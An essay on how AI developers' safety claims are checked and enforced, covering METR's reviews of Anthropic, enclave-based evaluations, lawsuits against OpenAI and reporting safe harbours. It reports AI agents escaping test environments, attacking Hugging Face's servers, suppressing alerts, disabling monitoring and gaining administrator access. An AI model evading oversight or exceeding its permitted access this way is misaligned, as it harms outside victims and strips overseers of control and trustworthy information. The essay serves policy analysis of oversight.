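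The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. It contained examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could correct the overly favourable impression left by the public report without publishing the examples, which is an advantage of giving an evaluator confidential material.

This review took place before the October terms applied. It was relatively light, based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but a developer with a veto can block a critical review, so published reviews may make developers' use of the veto look better than it is.

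For a second, deeper review, METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much development had accelerated, according to Boston 25 News. That month, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

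This time Anthropic did redact material. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

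Both reviews show that a checker can criticise the company that invited it in, at least when it takes no fee. They are weaker evidence about auditors in general, because METR is one donor-funded nonprofit with an unusually strong reputation. A profit-making auditor would depend more on its clients, and both the Illinois law and the proposed FRONTIER Act leave developers to hire their own auditors. Redactions also make the choice of checker more important, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever did.

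### Secrets, and how to protect them

Developers reply that they must choose evaluators they trust. A textile factory has few secrets an auditor could sell, while details of how a leading model works could be worth billions to a rival. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR evaluates models for several competing companies. A developer that had to accept a randomly chosen auditor might reasonably show it as little as possible.

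One answer is to reduce how much trust an evaluation requires. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's operator. Google supplied the model, AVERI supplied the test questions, and both approved the code in advance. Google could not see the questions, AVERI could not copy the model, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

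The encryption added less than an estimated 5% to the computing needed, and most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The public never saw a safety score, because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence. The method also can't replace interviews or searches of internal records, which are the best ways to discover that a developer left out a failed test.

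For that kind of work, a developer could help decide who is trustworthy without picking its own auditor. The auditors in Gujarat came from a list the regulator had certified. AI developers could likewise vet a list of firms for security and object to any that worked closely with a rival, and an outside body could then choose from the rest. With so few qualified evaluators, the choice might be between two or three. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Developers could also insist on a barrier like METR's, which keeps its team at Anthropic from sharing what it learns even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

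Developers could pay for checks without choosing who does them. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested that they pay into a common fund under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI itself refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

The fund could also pay a second evaluator to repeat part of each audit, as the colleges did in Gujarat. If repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit cost a fifth as much, it would add $200,000 a year. The second evaluator would need access to the same secrets, so developers would have to trust two organisations instead of one.

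## What enforcement has done so far, and whether it discourages disclosure

American authorities have begun to act against AI companies over their safety claims, mostly under old consumer laws. The table lists four cases by date. Texas settled its case without any admission by the company, and neither of the two lawsuits has reached a final judgment, so most of the accusations below are still unproven.

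| Case | Claim said to be false | Law | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, September 2024 | Its medical AI made a severe error less than once in 100,000 | Texas deceptive practices law | Fuller explanation of accuracy figures; no fine | Settled |
| The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI would add certain safeguards to models as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state sued | State would not comment |
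| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | ChatGPT is safe, including for teenagers | Florida deceptive practices law and common law | Damages, penalties and an injunction | Pending |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI tested its models securely and watched them closely | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Changed practices, surrendered profits and penalties | Pending |

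### An error rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which suggested that the system almost never invented anything dangerous. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate.

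Pieces denied any violation and paid no fine. For five years, it must either explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor check them. The settlement deters little by itself, because a company can still profit from a false claim if it expects only to have to correct it. But Texas was able to challenge a precise safety statistic without needing an AI-specific law or waiting for a patient to be harmed.

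### Two accusations under SB 53

The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex roughly a month after SB 53 took effect. Whether the complaint was valid depended on what OpenAI's framework meant. California's Department of Justice told Fortune it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the state had examined the accusation and rejected it or had never examined it.

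In September the group made a second accusation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This should be easier to settle than the first complaint, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. But SB 53 gives the group no right to sue, so enforcement still depends on the attorney general.

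### Chatbots, teenagers and the states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The state's Attorney General accuses them of putting speed and profit before safety, ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. One such assurance was a LinkedIn advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

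Some of the state's evidence comes from journalists. In a study by the BBC and other broadcasters, AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. The 45% figure may help show that chatbots are unreliable, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work.

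Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Digital Policy Alert reports that the state also asked the court for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Suing Altman personally could matter more than the size of any fine, because shareholders would bear most of a fine on the company.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on users, so they will test OpenAI's safety disclosures only where a state can show that a specific assurance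 was untrue.

### California against OpenAI

California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, a subject that developers usually cover in system cards and safety frameworks. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

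The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control, robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state says OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off models in testing and broke its own internal policies. According to the allegations reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

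The court may have to decide what a promise of close monitoring means. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports METR's statement to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If AI systems do the monitoring, a promise of constant oversight could be literally true and still mislead someone who imagined engineers watching.

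The title page of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are activities that harm a whole community. Neither of the state's two claims is under SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had already said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

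SB 53 could still support a case under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones and so lets the state punish breaches of other laws. The research institute LawAI expects California to enforce its training-data transparency law this way, since that law has no enforcement clause of its own.

The older law also helps the state because it doesn't require intent. OpenAI therefore couldn't defeat the deception claim just by invoking SB 53's good-faith exception.

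The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. A court could also count misleading statements, or the people who saw them, which might produce a much larger total. The surrendered profits might be even larger, but the state would have to show which profits came from the misconduct.

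OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It noted that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and introduced a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. The deception claim, however, largely concerns what OpenAI had said before the attack.

### Federal agencies and the European Commission

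Federal agencies have punished false claims about AI, but the best-known cases concern what a product could do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 case against Evolv involved something closer to a safety claim. Evolv sold AI-assisted weapon scanners to schools, and the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated their ability to find weapons. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement included no fine but let some schools cancel their contracts, so the sanction was lost sales.

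Anyone can file a complaint asking the FTC to investigate a developer, but the agency doesn't have to act on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center filed one, *In re OpenAI*, in October 2024. The European Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. These could eventually lead to fines, but they are not findings that either company said anything false.

### Who noticed

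State investigators challenged Pieces's error rate, and a watchdog comparing public documents made both accusations under SB 53. In Florida, journalists and researchers provided part of the evidence. The California case began with a victim's discovery. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its servers and described it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It made its own announcement on 21 July.

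Employees have had a smaller public role in these cases, although one may have tipped off an investigator privately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has invited anyone with relevant information, including insiders, to come forward, and his office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Official powers to demand documents have so far been more useful for finding out how large a problem is than for discovering it. California learned of the attack from public reports, but OpenAI told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80 incidents. The state still complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

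### Whether candour counted against OpenAI

Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer for another developer might conclude that their client should publish less about its failures.

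The four nonprofits suing five developers also use candid statements as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's warnings that AI could end the world, and an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic of about a 25% chance that things go very badly. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Executives can keep their forecasts to themselves, but Anthropic could not so easily have left out the insurance warning, because a company selling shares can be liable for omitting a material risk.

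Supporters of enforcement reply that a developer does worse if it hides an incident and someone else exposes it. The earlier condition for self-reporting applies here too. If an incident costs a developer D when it comes out, through lawsuits and lost business, and a hidden incident has a probability p of coming out, the extra penalty for hiding it, H, must satisfy

H > D × (1 − p) ÷ p.

The table shows how large the extra penalty must be if the incident costs $50 million.

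| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Smallest extra penalty that makes reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 10% | $450 million |

The Hugging Face attack belongs near the top of the table because the victim had already written about it publicly. California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems, and an incident like that belongs nearer the bottom because there may be no outside victim to notice it.

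The extra penalty also depends on whether the law required a report. According to Politico's reporting, cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, SB 53 did not require one for the Hugging Face attack, so it would have added no penalty for keeping quiet. Refusing to answer a subpoena is riskier, because a court can order a company to comply and punish it if it does not.

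OpenAI kept publishing safety information while California investigated it. The day before announcing the Hugging Face attack, it had disclosed another model's escape from a test environment, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes soon afterwards. In an update on 18 August, OpenAI said it had slowed some training while it tested its safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. OpenAI's list of incidents grew to 19 by mid-October.

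That is some evidence against the fear that investigations discourage disclosure. But a company that expects investigators to find the facts anyway has little reason to withhold them, so OpenAI might have been less open without an investigation. The lawsuit could also have a stronger effect than the investigation, and three weeks is too short to measure its effect.

OpenAI reported 80 incidents to the state, more than four times the 19 on its public list. The counts may cover different dates or use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything from the public. The gap may mean that companies will tell officials things they won't publish. But Bonta then used the figure in a lawsuit and a public statement, so the next developer he questions may answer more cautiously.

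### How readers treat silence

If readers assumed the worst whenever a company said nothing, lawsuits would discourage disclosure less, because silence would also hurt the company. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people make this assumption. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or leave the message blank. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more the higher the guess was.

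If unravelling had worked, every player with a number above 1 would have revealed it. Instead, players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding worked because many guessers were not suspicious enough of blank messages. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing, but most people who read a system card never get that feedback.

Film studios exploit the same mistake outside the laboratory. They sometimes keep a film from critics before its release, which ought to warn audiences that it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied more than a thousand films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more than otherwise expected. Fans tended to be disappointed by these films. Studios didn't choose which films to withhold at random, so unmeasured differences between them may account for some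 of the gain.

These findings strengthen the objection that punishing false statements will encourage silence. They also strengthen the case for compulsory disclosure, because the public can't be relied on to punish a company for saying nothing.

Compulsory disclosure can also fail to inform readers if the reports are hard to understand. In a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, players had to report the truth but could make the report as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because readers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them. A developer could similarly mention a failed test deep in a long system card without breaking a rule against omissions.

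California's training-data law also gives developers a lot of discretion. It requires a "high-level summary" of the data but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. LawAI noted that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. A developer could publish a few general sentences and argue that it had complied. xAI has challenged even this law in court, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation.

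### The incentive not to look

A penalty for hiding safety problems can also discourage a developer from looking for them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 that companies may investigate their products' risks more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about a bad result. Compulsory disclosure gives customers more of the information a company already has, but the company may choose to gather less.

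Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 70% chance of a good result, which would bring in $20 million of extra sales. A bad result would cost the developer $50 million if it became public. If the developer may hide a bad result, the test is worth 0.7 × $20 million − $1 million = $13 million on average, so the developer runs it. If the developer must publish either result, the test loses $2 million on average (0.7 × $20 million − 0.3 × $50 million − $1 million), so the developer doesn't run it.

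In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this problem disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, even when they weren't careless. Companies then gain nothing by hiding a danger, because customers know they will be compensated. This is unlikely to work for a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay. An authority could instead require the test, so that a developer could not avoid a bad result by not running it.

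### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Crimes and accidents are not protected. The scheme eventually received around 100,000 reports a year.

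That number shows that many people will report their mistakes under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how much safer flying became as a result. The scheme might work less well for AI. A report from one of hundreds of thousands of pilots is easy to make anonymous, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company even without naming it.

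A separate FAA scheme for airlines shows how protected reporting can go wrong. Under the scheme, an airline could normally avoid a fine if it reported a violation and stopped it at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines admitted that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline let it keep flying the planes, and they made about 1,450 more flights. FAA inspectors eventually told Congress, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. A safe harbour for AI developers would need someone to check that they had stopped and fixed what they reported.

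### Self-audits by polluters

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower fines to companies that find and report their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take back what the company gained by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

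Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Enforcement and leniency therefore seem to work better together. In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies weren't randomly assigned to report, so some may already have been planning to improve.

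In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those the agency found, and were often paperwork errors. A similar scheme for AI developers might bring in many reports of incorrect benchmark figures and few of hidden safeguard failures. Officials would still need to look for the serious cases themselves, as Short and Toffel's results also suggest.

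### Protecting the report without protecting the lie

The table compares five ways to make honesty safer for AI developers.

| Protection | What the developer must do | What it receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith exception, as in SB 53 | Make a statement honestly and on reasonable grounds | No penalty under that law if the statement proves wrong | Other laws may still apply |
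| Lower fines for self-reporting, as for polluters | Find, report and correct a violation | Removal of most or all of the punitive fine | Draws mainly minor violations |
| Confidential report to a body that doesn't punish, as in aviation | Report an accidental violation quickly | Anonymity and usually no penalty | Hard to keep a large developer anonymous |
| Report to government that stays out of public records, as in SB 53 | Report a serious incident by a deadline | Less publicity | An enforcer may see the report |
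| Compliance through another scheme | Sign a federal agreement or a recognised code | Exemption from separate state rules | A signature does not make later statements true |

OpenAI proposed the last of these in a 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European code of practice. This would spare developers duplicate rules. But if California gave up its own penalties, a developer could sign the code and publish a false system card, and only European or federal officials could act against it under AI-specific rules.

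A narrower safe harbour could protect a report of an incident without excusing earlier false statements. If a developer promptly reported that agents had escaped a test environment, the state could agree not to use that report to fine the developer for the escape. The state could still use evidence from victims, logs and employees, and could still punish the developer for falsely claiming that the environment was secure. Victims could keep their right to damages.

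Under such a rule, California could still have used Hugging Face's account of the attack, but its nuisance claim might have had to omit some of the incidents that OpenAI reported. The state would lose some cases it could otherwise win, but it might hear about more incidents before they harmed anyone outside the company. Developers that reported late, left out important facts or failed to fix the problem could lose the protection.

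A safe harbour doesn't help if developers never look for incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Compulsory monitoring would make it harder for a developer to avoid discovering incidents by choosing not to look, and every developer the law covered would bear the cost.

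OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers models that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. If agents took over the developer's own systems without threatening anyone else's, the incident might not count. Outsiders are especially unlikely to discover such incidents on their own, so a reporting law would need a broader definition to make developers disclose them.
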